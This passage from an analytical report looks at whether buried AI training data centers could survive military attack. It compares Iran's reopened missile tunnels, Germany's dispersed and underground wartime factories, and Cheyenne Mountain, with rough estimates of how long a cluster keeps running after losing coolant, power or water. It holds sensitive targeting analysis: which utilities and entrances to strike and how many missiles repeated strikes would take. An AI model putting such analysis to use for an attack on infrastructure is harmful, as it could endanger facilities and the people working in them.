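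Chips should also survive ground shock better than centrifuges. They have no rotors, and a power loss erases only the work done since the last checkpoint. The probable destruction of Fordow's centrifuges is therefore weak evidence that the same shock would destroy a hall of GPUs. Leaking hoses and broken optical connectors seem more likely, and technicians can replace those if they can still reach the hall.

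How deep a hall must be depends on the enemy's weapons. Only the United States has the GBU-57, the heaviest penetrator, and only the B-2 can currently deliver it in combat. A Chinese or Iranian cluster would therefore need protection against it, while an American one would face lighter foreign penetrators. Eight meters of cover at Natanz did not keep out Israel's smaller bombs. Eighty meters at Fordow was probably enough to stop a single GBU-57 from reaching the hall through solid rock, but weapons can improve after the digging is finished. Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) reported in September that a Pentagon agency had hurried to test munitions that may go deeper. An owner can respond by thickening a door or capping a shaft, but adding much more rock overhead requires digging a new hall.

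## Iran's missile tunnels and attacks on entrances, shafts and utilities

At Fordow, the United States dropped twelve of its heaviest bombs on two ventilation shafts. It did not have enough bunker-busting bombs to attack all of Iran's missile bases that way. In the war that began in February 2026, American and Israeli aircraft mostly bombed the tunnel entrances, to trap the missiles and their launchers inside. Iranian crews started digging within days, and by the end of May they had reopened most of the entrances.

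### Destroying a site or stopping it

Functional defeat stops a buried site from working but leaves its rooms intact, while structural defeat destroys the rooms. Only nuclear weapons can destroy targets deep underground or in tunnels, according to the National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005). The council counts a structure as deep if at least 20 meters of soil or rock cover its roof, so nearly any mountain site would qualify. The bombing of Fordow suggests an exception, because a bomb that falls down an open shaft doesn't have to get through the rock.

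An attacker who won't use nuclear weapons therefore looks for weaker points to attack. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Threats Go Deep*, one official describes a "functional-kill approach" of attacking the entrances or the pad outside where a launcher parks. Another says that every buried facility probably has several weak points.

Sepp (2000), in *Deeply Buried Facilities*, a paper for the US Air War College, explains that an underground site's daily operation depends on outside connections for power, water, sewage, ventilation and communications. Some sites can seal themselves off and run without them, but only for a limited time. Sepp uses the term "neutralization" for a range of results, from disrupting life support to entombing the site to annihilating it.

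He considers entombment more realistic for small facilities, because it works only if the attacker finds every opening. Real attacks have sometimes disappointed the US military. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Facing the Hard Truth*, the head of the Pentagon agency responsible for such targets inspected bombed caves in Afghanistan and then told the Senate that progress had been smaller than his agency had believed.

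Sepp was thinking mainly of command posts and weapons stores. He writes that if ventilation failed at such a site, the air might get stuffy, but the temperature would hardly change in the first 24 hours because the rock insulates the rooms. In a gigawatt data center, the same insulation would trap the computers' heat.

### How Iran's bases were sealed and reopened

Iran's missile bases are tunnel systems, and trucks carry the missiles outside to launch them. Many lie under hundreds of meters of rock, according to Gulf News' *Underground arsenal*. Airstrikes had damaged at least one of them by the end of the twelve-day war of June 2025. Satellite images published by Noon Post show the Shiraz South base damaged on 3 July 2025 and rebuilt, with the debris cleared, by 30 January 2026. The repair took less than seven months, possibly much less.

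The evidence from 2026 is much better. In the fourth week of the war, The Statesman's *Geology as warfare* reported that CNN had examined satellite images of 27 bases with 107 tunnels and found that the attackers had struck 77% of the visible entrances. Globes' *Iran's underground missile bases immune to attack* credits the 77% figure to the Alma Research Institute in Israel. Digging equipment appeared at bombed entrances within about two days. Aircraft bombed a base near Yazd twice in the opening week and then a third time.

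The attackers also bombed the diggers, but Iran still cleared enough entrances to keep firing missiles throughout the war, "though at vastly reduced rates", according to CNN's account in GDN Online. Blocked tunnels explain only part of that reduction. Aircraft also cratered the roads and hunted launchers in the open, and Iran may have been saving missiles.

The work sped up after a ceasefire in early April. Kurdistan 24's *Iran Digging for Buried Missile Launchers* describes images from 10 April that show loaders and trucks at tunnels near Khomeyn and Tabriz. By 12 May, crews had opened four of the five entrances at Dezful. L'Orient Today's *Iran has cleared most tunnel entrances at its missile facilities* (2026) reported that CNN counted 50 open entrances at the end of May, out of 69 that the attackers had struck at 18 bases. American intelligence sources told CNN that Iran had "exceeded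 all timelines" for its recovery, according to The Media Line's *US Intelligence*. The strike planners had apparently expected the tunnels to stay shut longer.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) describes classified American assessments from early May that found about 90% of Iran's underground missile sites partly or fully operational, and 30 of the 33 sites along the Strait of Hormuz accessible. The 90% is compatible with CNN's lower figure of 72% because a base needs only one open entrance, and CNN's bases had nearly four struck entrances each. If crews had a 72% chance of reopening each entrance, independently of the others, a base with four struck entrances would have only a 0.6% chance (0.28⁴) of all four staying shut. But three of the 33 Hormuz sites, or 9%, were still completely shut, which suggests that the attackers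 hit some bases much harder than others or that some tunnels were harder to clear.

### Why the assessments conflict

Iran's missiles were fairly safe while they stayed inside the mountain, but Iran could use them only by sending them out through a few known entrances. Two articles in March each described part of this system. To Vima's *Iran's underground missile cities have become one of its biggest vulnerabilities* presented the tunnels as a mistake, because aircraft were circling over the bases and hitting launchers as they came out. Globes called the tunnels immune to attack in its headline.

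Officials disagreed even more about how much was left.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | Israeli military | About 75% of launchers destroyed |
| 8 April | US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | Iran's military "combat-ineffective for years to come" |
| April | US intelligence | About half of the launchers possibly intact |
| Early May | US intelligence | About 70% of mobile launchers and 70% of missiles left |
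| July | Israeli military officials | Many strikes only collapsed entrances |

A launcher behind a blocked entrance is undamaged but unusable, so an official could count it as either lost or surviving. That may explain some of the gap between the Israeli figure and the American ones, and part of the apparent recovery between April and May. Iran had also begun replacing launchers, according to intelligence assessments cited by Gulf News. The White House dismissed the May assessments and repeated that Iran's military had been "crushed". The intelligence estimates came from unnamed sources. Anyone with satellite images could still check that the entrances were open, but not the condition of the missiles inside.

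The Israeli officials' account comes from a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Express Tribune's *Iran rapidly rebuilds missile sites, key infrastructure despite months of airstrikes* (2026). It also reports that Iran's crews, though quick, were still excavating at Dezful months after the strikes.

Fighting resumed in July. Iran killed three American soldiers in Jordan and bombed power and water plants in Kuwait for several days in a row, and Kuwaitis said the raids felt more intense than in March (Reason's *The Iran War Is Back, Sort Of* (2026)). The attacks on Iran had not ended its ability to strike its neighbors. However, drones may have done much of this damage, and Iran can launch them without reopening a tunnel.

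Iran seems to have concluded that building underground is worthwhile. In November, analysts working with the BBC found new digging at two missile sites and repairs or construction at 12 other bases, according to Arab News' *Satellite images show major building work underway at Iranian military sites*. A former CIA analyst thinks one of the excavations may be for moving missile production underground.

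### What a data center cannot close

A missile base can keep its doors shut for a month and still have its missiles. It needs an opening only for the few minutes a launcher takes to drive out. A training cluster has to draw power from outside and release heat the whole time it runs, so an attacker does not need to time a strike as carefully.

The table assumes that the example cluster uses grid power and river water and has the compact layout, with 2 million cubic meters of halls and tunnels. Each row also assumes that everything else keeps working. The times are rough estimates from simple arithmetic.

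| What stops | How long training continues |
|---|---|
| Coolant flow through the racks | About 20 seconds |
| River water, or air if it carries away the heat | 10 to 15 minutes; a day with a reservoir |
| Grid power | A fraction of a second without batteries; two hours with 520 battery containers |
| Gas supply, if the site has its own turbines | About 8 minutes |
| Fresh air for the staff | About 11 weeks, if there is no fire |
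| Fiber-optic lines | Possibly to the end of the run |
| Access for people and equipment | Weeks to months, with growing losses |

The cooling times follow from one formula:

t = C × ΔT ÷ P

Suppose a GPU draws 1,200 watts, and the chip, its metal plate and the coolant trapped there take 800 joules to warm by one degree. If the coolant stops flowing with 30°C to spare, the GPU has 800 × 30 ÷ 1,200 = 20 seconds before it slows down or switches itself off, usually without damage. The coolant pumps can sit deep inside the mountain with their own batteries, so an attacker would have trouble reaching them directly.

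The river supply is more exposed. When it fails, the inner loop keeps circulating but warms by almost 3°C a minute, so a 30°C margin lasts a little over 10 minutes. If the loop water started cold enough to warm by 43°C, operators would have 15 minutes. They would have about the same time if the air ducts were blocked, because the loop would have nowhere to release its heat.

A total power failure endangers the chips less than a pump failure does, because chips without power stop producing heat immediately. Backup engines could take over from the batteries and run for as long as they had fuel and air.

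With its own gas turbines, the site could run briefly on the gas left in the pipe after a break. One kilometer of pipe 40 centimeters across, at 50 times atmospheric pressure, holds about 6,300 cubic meters of gas, measured at normal pressure. The less efficient of the two gas plants considered earlier would burn that in 90 seconds. If the break were 10 kilometers away and the turbines could use half of the gas before the pressure fell too low, they would run for about eight minutes.

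People can last much longer than machines in a space this large. If 200 staff each exhale 25 liters of carbon dioxide an hour, it would take about 11 weeks for the gas to reach 0.5%, a common workplace limit, in 2 million cubic meters of air. Smoke, or any engine drawing its air from the halls, would shorten this time drastically.

Losing the fiber-optic lines need not stop training, because the owner can store the training data on site. A data set of 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read, takes up about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token. But training that relies on outside websites or other data centers would stop, and remote engineers could no longer supervise the run. Checkpoints would also be hard to send off site. A full checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights might take up 14 terabytes, which would take 31 hours to send over a radio or satellite link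 carrying one gigabit a second.

A blocked road tunnel would reduce the cluster's capacity gradually. At the failure rate Meta recorded with Llama 3, the example cluster would have about 190 interruptions a day. If each one permanently disabled a tray of four GPUs, the cluster would lose almost 6% of its GPUs in a month. Technicians and spare parts already inside would slow this loss, and some failures need only a restart. But if the road tunnel also holds the power cables or water pipes, the explosion that blocks it would stop training within minutes.

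### Rubble and machinery

Clearing rubble is fairly quick if the crew isn't under attack. Suppose an explosion brings down 30 meters of a tunnel with a cross-section of 100 square meters. That is 3,000 cubic meters of solid rock, or about 4,500 once broken. A large loader moving 100 cubic meters an hour would need 45 hours to clear it, plus the time needed to bolt and support the roof. Iran's record fits an estimate of days to weeks for an easy entrance and longer for a difficult one.

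Iran used ordinary bulldozers, loaders and dump trucks to clear tunnel entrances. Timur Kadyshev, a missile expert at the University of Hamburg, contrasted these machines with the sophisticated and very expensive weapons that had done the damage. Iran also has a tunneling industry, which European companies have supplied with boring machines for civilian projects (Vujanovic (2026), in *Iran's 'missile cities'*), but it didn't need boring machines to clear an entrance.

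The missile bases are encouraging evidence about blocked entrances but poor evidence about how fast a data center could recover. Most of what Iran had to bring back into use was undamaged inside the mountain and could be reached by digging. A data center with damaged transformers or pumps would need replacements, and pumps that move 24 cubic meters of water a second are usually made to order. Amazon's engineers in the Gulf had no tunnels to dig out, yet they still had not restored normal service after more than eight months.

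### What the defender can do

The owner can build more water routes than the cluster needs. With three separate routes, each able to carry half of the flow, the cluster would run at full power after losing one and at half power after losing two. The extra route adds little digging, since the pipes for the whole flow require only about 8,000 cubic meters of excavation. Pump houses cost more than the digging, and the routes must not meet at a single junction or share a power line. Each extra opening also gives blast or water another way in.

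A long tunnel weakens a blast wave before it reaches the halls. Sepp cites studies in which the wave died out if the tunnel was 500 times as long as it was wide. A road tunnel with a cross-section of 100 square meters is about 11 meters across, so it would have to be 5.6 kilometers long to have this effect. Blast doors are cheaper. Air shafts can have blast valves, which the pressure wave pushes shut within milliseconds.

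Water pipes can't use a valve like that. If a valve suddenly stops moving water, the pressure jumps by:

Δp = ρ × a × v = 1,000 kg/m³ × 1,200 m/s × 3 m/s = 3.6 million pascals

Here ρ is the density of water, a is the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe and v is the speed of the flow. The pressure jumps by about 36 atmospheres, which could burst the pipe that the valve was supposed to protect. The valves therefore have to close slowly, and a surge chamber (a tank that absorbs the pressure) has to handle whatever arrives before they have closed.

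Burying the pipes outside the mountain protects them from drones and fragments and makes them harder to locate. A near miss may not damage them; Sepp notes that underground rooms can survive a weapon that lands 50 feet (15 meters) away. But the pipes lead to intakes and pumps. If these are also put underground, as Lefdal does with its heat exchangers, only the underwater ends of the pipes remain exposed, and the main threats there are divers and underwater drones. Underwater repairs would also be slower than repairs on land.

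Decoys suit small sites better than large ones. Sepp describes false vents with heaters inside to make them look warm to a satellite. At the example cluster, a false outlet imitating one of the three real ones would have to release about 330 MW of heat. The cheapest source of that much heat is the cluster itself, but using it would make the outlet a real one. Sean O'Connor of the intelligence firm Janes doubts that Iran's new excavations are meant to deceive, since such a project would be expensive and probably achieve little (Prensa Libre's *Las imágenes satelitales que muestran importantes obras de construcción*).

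Iran may also have moved some launchers and missiles out of the bunkers once aircraft began watching the entrances, according to NDTV's *Iran Built Underground 'Missile Cities' For Years. Now, It's Shifting Tracks*. The launchers are trucks, whereas a data center's owner can't move 6,400 racks connected to fixed pipes in the same way.

Repair crews need air defense to protect them from the next attack. Iran's crews lost machines because they worked while enemy aircraft were overhead. Keeping loaders and spare pumps inside the mountain would let a crew start from within, but somebody would still have to work at the riverbank. Even imperfect air defense helps, because aircraft that can't circle safely can't watch for bulldozers. But air defenses are also attacked, and the American military listed air defense sites and radars among the targets it struck on 1 September, according to Al-Monitor's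 *US and Iran exchange attacks as lull in war appears over* (2026).

### Pausing a training run

If all of this fails and the cooling water stops, the owner still has the chips, the building and the latest checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, the run loses at most an hour of computation plus the repair time. A missile in a computing hall, by contrast, could destroy billions of dollars' worth of equipment.

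A pause may be all the attacker wants. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a state disabling a rival's project before it is complete, and a delay of some months could be enough if the attacker used them to catch up or to negotiate. The attacker could also repeat the strike. If repairs take D days and a new attack comes every T days, the cluster runs for a share of the time equal to:

(T − D) ÷ T

With ten days of repairs and an attack every two weeks, the data center would run for 4 of every 14 days, or 29% of the time. A 90-day training run would then take 315 days, and the data center would have to survive about 23 attacks. At ten missiles per attack, the attacker would fire 230. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in May that the United States fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the 2026 war, about ten times what it buys in a year. Firing 230 would therefore be expensive but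 possible for the United States.

Iran's missile force was harder to suppress because it was spread over dozens of bases, each with several entrances, and because the bombing paused in April, after which crews did most of their digging. A single training cluster would not be dispersed in this way, and its owner could hope for a pause only if the attacker agreed to a ceasefire or ran short of weapons.

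## German underground factories, 1943 to 1945

In 1944, Germany dispersed its aircraft industry among hundreds of small plants to protect it from Allied bombers, as Iran has done with its missile bases. Germany also moved some of its most valued production into mines and tunnels. Most of the new plants survived the bombing, but by early 1945 they were running out of parts, power and transport.

The main evidence on both programs comes from two US Strategic Bombing Survey reports, the *Summary Report* (1945) and the more detailed *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947). The Survey was a commission that inspected German plants, seized government records and questioned surviving officials. Its staff noticed that the officials tended to blame one another.

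### From 27 plants to 300

Before the war, Germany built its new aircraft plants in open country and divided each into separate buildings. The Air Ministry completed a plan for dispersing the whole industry in 1942, but the high command did not like the plan and manufacturers thought it costly. The general order to disperse came only in February 1944. That month, American bombers hit 23 airframe plants and three engine plants within six days.

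A new task force, the Jägerstab or Fighter Staff, took charge of fighter production. It brought together the ministries, private companies and the SS, according to *The Jägerstab*, a page from the German remembrance project Landsberg-Kaufering Erinnern. Its chief, Karl-Otto Saur, planned to replace 27 main aircraft plants with 729 small ones, and about 300 of the small plants were in use when the war ended. Engine makers spread 51 plants over 249 locations between April and August 1944.

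Companies found their own sites, such as textile mills and tram depots, and sent their workers along with the machines. Before a move, they often ran extra shifts to stockpile parts so that assembly could continue while the machines were in transit.

Messerschmitt also built wooden factories in forests. At Horgau, near Augsburg, 845 workers made wings, noses and tails for the Me 262 jet fighter under green roofs hidden by treetops. The Allies never located any of these plants. Dispersal confused Allied intelligence, which helps explain why the Allies estimated German output for 1944 at 22,440 aircraft when the air force received 39,807.

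The ball-bearing industry had to disperse sooner. Plants around Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's bearings, and American bombers attacked them in August and October 1943. According to the Survey's summary, output returned to its earlier level in autumn 1944, after further raids, but the Survey's aircraft report describes production as almost normal within three months. According to both reports, arms production hardly suffered. The government confiscated every stock of bearings and rationed them, and designers removed up to 80% of the bearings from airframes.

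| Product | Before | After the first heavy raids | Later peak or recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft of all types, per month | 2,337 (July 1943) | 2,015 (January 1944) | 4,007 (July 1944) |
| Ball bearings | Normal output | 35% of normal at Schweinfurt (September 1943) | Normal output by autumn 1944 at the latest |
| V-2 rockets, per month | Test models only | 50 (January 1944) | 700 to 865 (winter 1944–45) |

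### What dispersal cost

Parts that had once moved between neighboring buildings now traveled between towns, sometimes several hundred miles apart. The master jigs also had to travel. Each plant used these steel frames to check that its wings and tails would fit parts made at other plants. When transport broke down, the plants could no longer make these checks. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, complained that landing-gear wheels did not always match.

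The industry also ran short of people who could manage a plant. A senior industry official estimated that dispersal required 20% more workers, for jobs such as transport and inspection, and that the share of staff in such supporting roles rose from a little over 40% to more than 50%. These estimates are consistent, since adding 20 supporting workers to a workforce of 100 that already had 42 would raise their share to 62 out of 120, or 52%.

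Some moves did more harm than the bombing. BMW began moving engine production from Munich to a railway tunnel in Alsace in June 1944, then had to bring it back that autumn as the Allied armies advanced. It lost several thousand engines through the move, more than it had lost to earlier bombing. Junkers spent 50 million Reichsmarks on dispersal and lost three months of engine production when it moved into tunnels.

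The loss of quality was smaller. Some aluminum parts came out of heat treatment with the wrong strength, and gaps appeared between sheets of the aircraft's skin. But the US Strategic Bombing Survey's aircraft report found no conclusive evidence that production faults had reduced performance by more than 5 to 10%.

### Mines, tunnels and concrete domes

Industrialists disliked working underground, but they lost so much time to air raids and alerts that many came to accept it. The government paid for the moves and searched the country for mines, tunnels and fortifications. The table compares some of the results with a forest factory.

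| Site | Floor area planned | Result by the end of the war |
|---|---|---|
| Forest factory, Gauting | 14,900 m² | All built, in two months |
| Underground plant, Kematen | 8,000 m² | 2,500 m² after ten months |
| Gypsum mine near Heidelberg ("Goldfisch") | about 46,000 m² | In use, with power and water works unfinished |
| Tunnels near Nordhausen | – | about 111,000 m² in use |
| Two concrete bunkers in Bavaria | 186,000 m² | About half built |

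Messerschmitt compiled the figures for Gauting and Kematen itself. Gauting cost 700,000 Reichsmarks and Kematen almost 4.1 million, or 13 times as much per square meter of productive floor. Even if that money would have covered everything planned at Kematen, the plant would still have cost about 11 times as much per square meter of total floor area. In return, Kematen lost no working time to air raids, while Gauting lost 50 hours a month.

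Planners sometimes overestimated the space they had. *Chapter Two Porta Westfalica*, a dissertation chapter, describes a March 1944 plan to get 11,000 square meters from one cavern. The cavern was 1,035 meters long and averaged 7.5 meters wide, or about 7,800 square meters, so the plan required either a second floor or more digging.

The bunkers were to be concrete domes about 24 meters high, with shells 6 to 9 meters thick. The idea came from submarine pens, whose 3.7-meter roofs had withstood Allied bombs. Landsberg-Kaufering Erinnern's *Underground relocations and workplaces* describes plans for six bunkers that, together or individually, would have needed up to 10,000 people per plant per shift. The target was about 300 aircraft a month. Shortages of steel and cement delayed the bunkers. A shell 6 to 9 meters thick might not keep out a GBU-57 bomb, which reportedly penetrates 8 meters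 of very strong concrete.

Daimler-Benz planned to bring 7,000 workers and 2,500 machine tools into Goldfisch, the mine near Heidelberg, to make aircraft engine parts. The single entrance was too small, so builders added a second. Damp damaged the machines, and managers left the tunnel entrances open for ventilation, which made many workers ill. Falling rock killed people in one tunnel. After the bombed main engine works moved its machine shop to the mine, output recovered to only 70% of the earlier rate.

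Access was a common problem at deep sites. Another engine maker had to take large machines apart to fit them down the shaft of a salt mine. In a salt mine near Magdeburg, 2,400 workers depended on an elevator with limited capacity to reach a level 490 meters down, so people were constantly going up and down.

### Mittelwerk

The best-known of these factories built the V-2, a rocket 14 meters long that could carry a one-tonne warhead about 340 km. Engineers built the first V-2s at Peenemünde, a research station on the Baltic. After British bombers attacked it in August 1943, the government moved production to tunnels in the Kohnstein, a mountain near Nordhausen. A private company had begun digging the tunnels in 1936, and they had since held reserves of oil and gasoline.

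Two main tunnels, each about 1,700 meters long, 11 meters wide and 8 meters high, ran roughly parallel under 43 to 61 meters of rock. Forty-seven cross tunnels connected them. Workers made parts in the cross tunnels and passed them to the assembly line in a main tunnel. Trains could enter the mountain, so crews loaded the finished rockets out of sight. The state-owned Mittelwerk company built V-2 rockets and V-1 flying bombs in about half the space, and Junkers built aircraft engines in the rest.

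Concentration-camp prisoners did most of the construction and conversion work, under inhumane conditions, according to Gedenkstätte Porta's memorial exhibition text *Whatever it takes*. During the first winter, prisoners also had to sleep in the tunnels, amid dust and noise, with hardly any water or sanitation. Once the factory was running, about 6,000 prisoners and 3,100 Germans worked an average of 70 hours a week on the two weapons. The SS held some 20,000 people behind electrified fences at a camp just outside the tunnels.

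The US Strategic Bombing Survey's aircraft report notes that the death rate was high, but discusses it mainly as a cause of labor turnover. Historians usually estimate that about 60,000 prisoners passed through Mittelbau-Dora, the system of camps around the mountain, and that about 20,000 of them died. Many died of hunger, exhaustion and disease, the SS executed others, and more died when it evacuated the camps in 1945. The camps also supplied labor for other tunnels, so not all of the dead had worked on rockets. By comparison, the roughly 1,000 V-2s that landed in the London area killed about 2,700 people.

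Crews began installing tools in September 1943, but the plant was not ready for full production until August 1944, even though many of the tunnels already existed and the SS could work prisoners to death. No lawful project could use such labor, so the schedule is a poor guide to how quickly a company could equip an underground data center.

The factory's director estimated that it built 6,400 rockets. Ministry records list 5,951 from all sources, and some of the later figures in both series may be plans rather than deliveries. By either count, the monthly rate never came near the 2,000 the government first wanted. The main delay came from a fault in the rockets, not from bombing. In early 1944 about 80% of the rockets fired were bursting in the air, and Hitler cut production until engineers had corrected the fault.

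Nobody bombed the tunnels directly, so Mittelwerk is weak evidence of how a buried factory withstands attack. The Survey judged that no raid would have stopped production for long, but that destroying the power stations, some 16 km away, would have interrupted it. Production also depended on a single factory in Austria for the rocket's fuel pump, and Allied intelligence had failed to identify that factory as a target.

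### The dispute over the 1944 peak

German aircraft output almost exactly doubled between January and July 1944, while companies were dispersing their plants under the heaviest raids. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's summary gives much of the credit to the Fighter Staff, which had put idle machines to work, reorganized bad management and, "most important of all", divided production into small units that bombers could hardly hit.

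The US Strategic Bombing Survey's aircraft report argues that most of the increase in aircraft production was already under way. The government had ordered many more aircraft in August and October 1943, and manufacturers had ordered materials to match. Raids that autumn mainly hit final assembly, so finished parts piled up. The Fighter Staff then got those parts assembled into aircraft, partly by threatening to send managers to Dachau.

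This account fits the timing better. A move normally lowered a plant's output for a while, so an order to disperse in February could hardly have raised production in March. The industry also had at least twice the plant and equipment it needed, and the Fighter Staff lengthened the working week from 50 or 60 hours to 72. The shift from bombers to lighter fighters explains little of the increase, because from February to July the combined airframe weight of the aircraft built rose by 98%, almost as much as their number, which rose by 109%.

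Dispersal probably helped to protect that output. The aircraft report estimates that Germany lost about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, half to direct damage and half to dispersal and the inefficiency it caused, but that without dispersal the loss would probably have been as large or larger. The real loss may have been smaller, because the estimate is the difference between planned and actual production, and the report calls the plans from July 1944 onward "fantasy" programs. The dispersed plants were also bombed less heavily than the old ones, because from May 1944 the Allies were shifting their attacks to oil targets.

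The Survey could not work out what had happened to all the new fighters, and suggested that the German figures for the peak might be inflated. Pilots were in any case a tighter limit than aircraft, since in the first five months of 1944 the air force lost a number of fighter pilots equal to its entire fighter pilot force. Underground factories contributed little to the peak. The largest planned complex for the Me 262 was not due to start production until March 1945.

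### Fuel plants and railways

The Allies began bombing synthetic fuel plants in May 1944. Production fell from more than 300,000 tons a month to 17,000 in September. By January 1945 Germany was building almost no aircraft except jets because it had no gasoline for other types.

Repairs at Leuna, the largest of the fuel plants, restored less capacity after each round of attacks. The plant recovered to 75% of capacity after the raids in May, then to 53% and 35% after the next two raids. Attacks in late July closed it again, and further raids kept it closed until mid-October, after which it never exceeded 28%. The Allies dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on Leuna in 22 raids, and its output averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. Germany put as many as 350,000 men to work on its fuel plants, including new underground ones that it never completed.

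The earlier estimate that a cluster attacked every two weeks would run 29% of the time assumed that every repair took ten days. Leuna suggests this is optimistic, because later repairs may take longer as spare parts run out and temporary fixes accumulate.

Dispersed factories were especially vulnerable to the bombing of railways, because a wing in one town was useless without a fuselage from another. In late 1944, assembly plants that bombers could hardly hit were short of engines and other parts. Mittelwerk also depended on the railways, and its production collapsed in early April 1945, when they could no longer carry rockets or fuel to the launching sites.

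Goldfisch suffered a functional defeat, meaning that it stopped working while its rooms were still intact. On 23 March 1945, bombers attacking a nearby railway bridge damaged the plant's power cables, main water plant, access road and railway, apparently by accident. The bombs that fell on the hill only dislodged a few rocks. Daimler-Benz managers concluded that an underground plant needed at least its own power, water, forge and foundry, and that without them "working underground is a hopeless undertaking".

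### Machine tools and AI chips

AI chips are at least as easy to move as machine tools, as Yandex's three supercomputers showed, but finding a site with enough power for them is much harder. A textile mill or a mine could often power a workshop, but not a cluster that draws a gigawatt. The 2,500 machine tools planned for Goldfisch would have needed 12.5 MW if they drew an average of 5 kW each, which is probably an overestimate. That is one-eightieth of what the example cluster draws, and about 270 watts per square meter of floor, compared with 2,700 to 5,000 for the cluster.

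Splitting the cluster among 300 sites, as Germany split its factories, would solve the power problem. Each site would hold about 21 racks and draw 3.3 MW, which many commercial buildings could provide. Chips that process users' requests could be spread out this way, and the UAE's proposed network of data centers could use them.

Chips that train a single model together have to exchange results throughout the run, whereas a lathe can make crankshafts all week without any contact with the factory that will use them. German manufacturers also tried to keep a month's supply of engines in reserve, but training chips cannot build up a reserve because each step of the calculation depends on the one before. A checkpoint saves past work, but it does not allow half of the chips to continue the run while the other half are being moved.

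German industry also made up for lost machines by running the remaining ones longer. A plant on a 55-hour week uses its machines for a third of the week, which leaves plenty of time for a second shift. A training cluster already runs day and night, so it has no spare hours to make up for lost hardware.

Machine tools withstood bombing well. By September 1944 bombing had destroyed only about 5% of those in aircraft engine plants, and crews often dug machines out of the rubble and soon had them running again. But fire ruined their motors and electrical controls. GPU racks are more like those controls than like a steel press, so a fire in a data hall would probably destroy far more than 5% of them.

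The cluster depends less on railways than the factories did, because it needs no daily trainloads of steel or engines and its product is a file. Bombing the railways would hardly affect it until spare parts ran out, but a loss of power and water like the one that stopped Goldfisch would stop it within minutes.

A government could also replace lost chips as Germany replaced ball bearings, by confiscating them from other users. Cloud companies have millions of chips. But unlike bearings, which worked in any machine they fitted, 400,000 confiscated GPUs would still need a gigawatt site.

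## Cheyenne Mountain and how long a sealed cluster could run

The managers of the Goldfisch mine concluded in 1945 that an underground plant needed its own power and water. The Cheyenne Mountain complex in Colorado has both, and is the best-known example of a bunker that can keep working with its doors closed. It opened in 1966 as the command center of NORAD, the American and Canadian organization that watches for air and missile attacks. NORAD later outgrew the complex, which is hard to enlarge because there is granite behind the walls, as the complex's deputy director noted in Air & Space's *The Secret World of NORAD* (2018). NORAD's main center is now at a nearby base, and the mountain holds the backup center.

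### A bunker built for a month

Miners dug out the complex in 367 days, according to Chavana's *Airmen operate America's fortress*. They removed about 350,000 cubic meters of broken rock, equivalent to some 235,000 cubic meters of solid granite. The main chambers lie under about 600 meters of rock. Their volume is roughly 175,000 cubic meters, based on the dimensions in the fact sheet *Pinetree Line Miscellaneous*.

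Fifteen steel buildings stand in these chambers without touching the rock. They rest on 1,319 steel springs, each weighing about 450 kg, which let them move 30 centimeters in any direction. Military Wiki's *Cheyenne Mountain nuclear bunker* counts 937 springs under the first 11 buildings, or one for every 17 square meters of floor. At that ratio, the compact layout of the example cluster would need about 12,000 springs, and probably more because computer racks weigh more than office furniture.

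The 25-ton blast doors can close in 40 seconds, according to Roughton's *Beyond the Blast Doors*. Valves on the air, water, fuel and sewer lines also shut when sensors at the portals detect a blast wave. The air valves cannot stay shut for long, because the breath of 500 people, about the usual number inside, would raise the carbon dioxide in the main chambers to 0.5% in less than three days. The complex therefore draws in outside air through filters that remove chemical, biological and radioactive particles. Jensen notes in *Touring CMAFS an eye-opening experience* that it also filters the air for its engines.

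The city of Colorado Springs normally supplies the electricity. If that fails, 1,500 batteries supply power until six diesel generators start. Each generator delivers 1,750 kW, or 10.5 MW in total, and the fuel reservoir holds about 500,000 gallons (1,900 cubic meters). At 40% efficiency, a cubic meter of diesel yields 4 MWh of electricity, so a full reservoir would run all six generators for 30 days.

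That matches the 30 days of supplies reported in the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Cheyenne Mountain Air Force Station (NORAD), Colorado*. Route Fifty's *Computers, bodies warm up DOD's cold mountain* (1998) gives "more than a month" for food and water, while Air & Space reports that electricity would last for months. These can all be true because the complex does not have to run at full output. According to the U.S. Space Force's *October is Air Force Energy Action Month*, technicians disconnect the mountain from the grid during an outage, switch off less important equipment and move the rest to diesel power. Two generators running at full output would use up the fuel in 90 days.

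Published figures for the water supply range from 1.5 million gallons to more than 7 million. Wikipedia's *Cheyenne Mountain Complex* gives the most useful breakdown, listing a 17,000-cubic-meter reservoir that serves as a heat sink and a separate 5,700-cubic-meter water reserve. Together they hold six million gallons, which matches the total in two of the other accounts. If the heat sink could warm by 30°C, it could absorb 10.5 MW for about 56 hours, not counting the engines' own waste heat. A spring inside the mountain adds about 530 cubic meters a day, which could remove another 0.8 MW. To last a month, the complex would have to use far less power than its generators can supply, or release heat outside.

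### Fuel and water for a gigawatt

The example cluster draws 95 times as much power as Cheyenne Mountain's six generators can deliver. The mountain's diesel would run the cluster for less than eight hours, and the heat sink would absorb its heat for 36 minutes.

Diesel contains about 36 billion joules per cubic meter. At 40% efficiency, the cluster would burn this much a day:

V = 8.64 × 10¹³ J ÷ (0.4 × 36 × 10⁹ J/m³) = 6,000 m³

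The table adds 48,000 cubic meters of cooling water a day, the figure calculated earlier for evaporative towers, and supplies for 200 staff. The assumed supplies are 250 liters of water and two kilograms of packed food per person per day. The water allowance is close to the rate Air & Space uses for Cheyenne Mountain.

| Stock | Per day | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel | 6,000 m³ | 180,000 m³ | 540,000 m³ |
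| Cooling water | 48,000 m³ | 1.44 million m³ | 4.32 million m³ |
| Water for staff | 50 m³ | 1,500 m³ | 4,500 m³ |
| Food | 0.4 tonnes | 12 tonnes | 36 tonnes |

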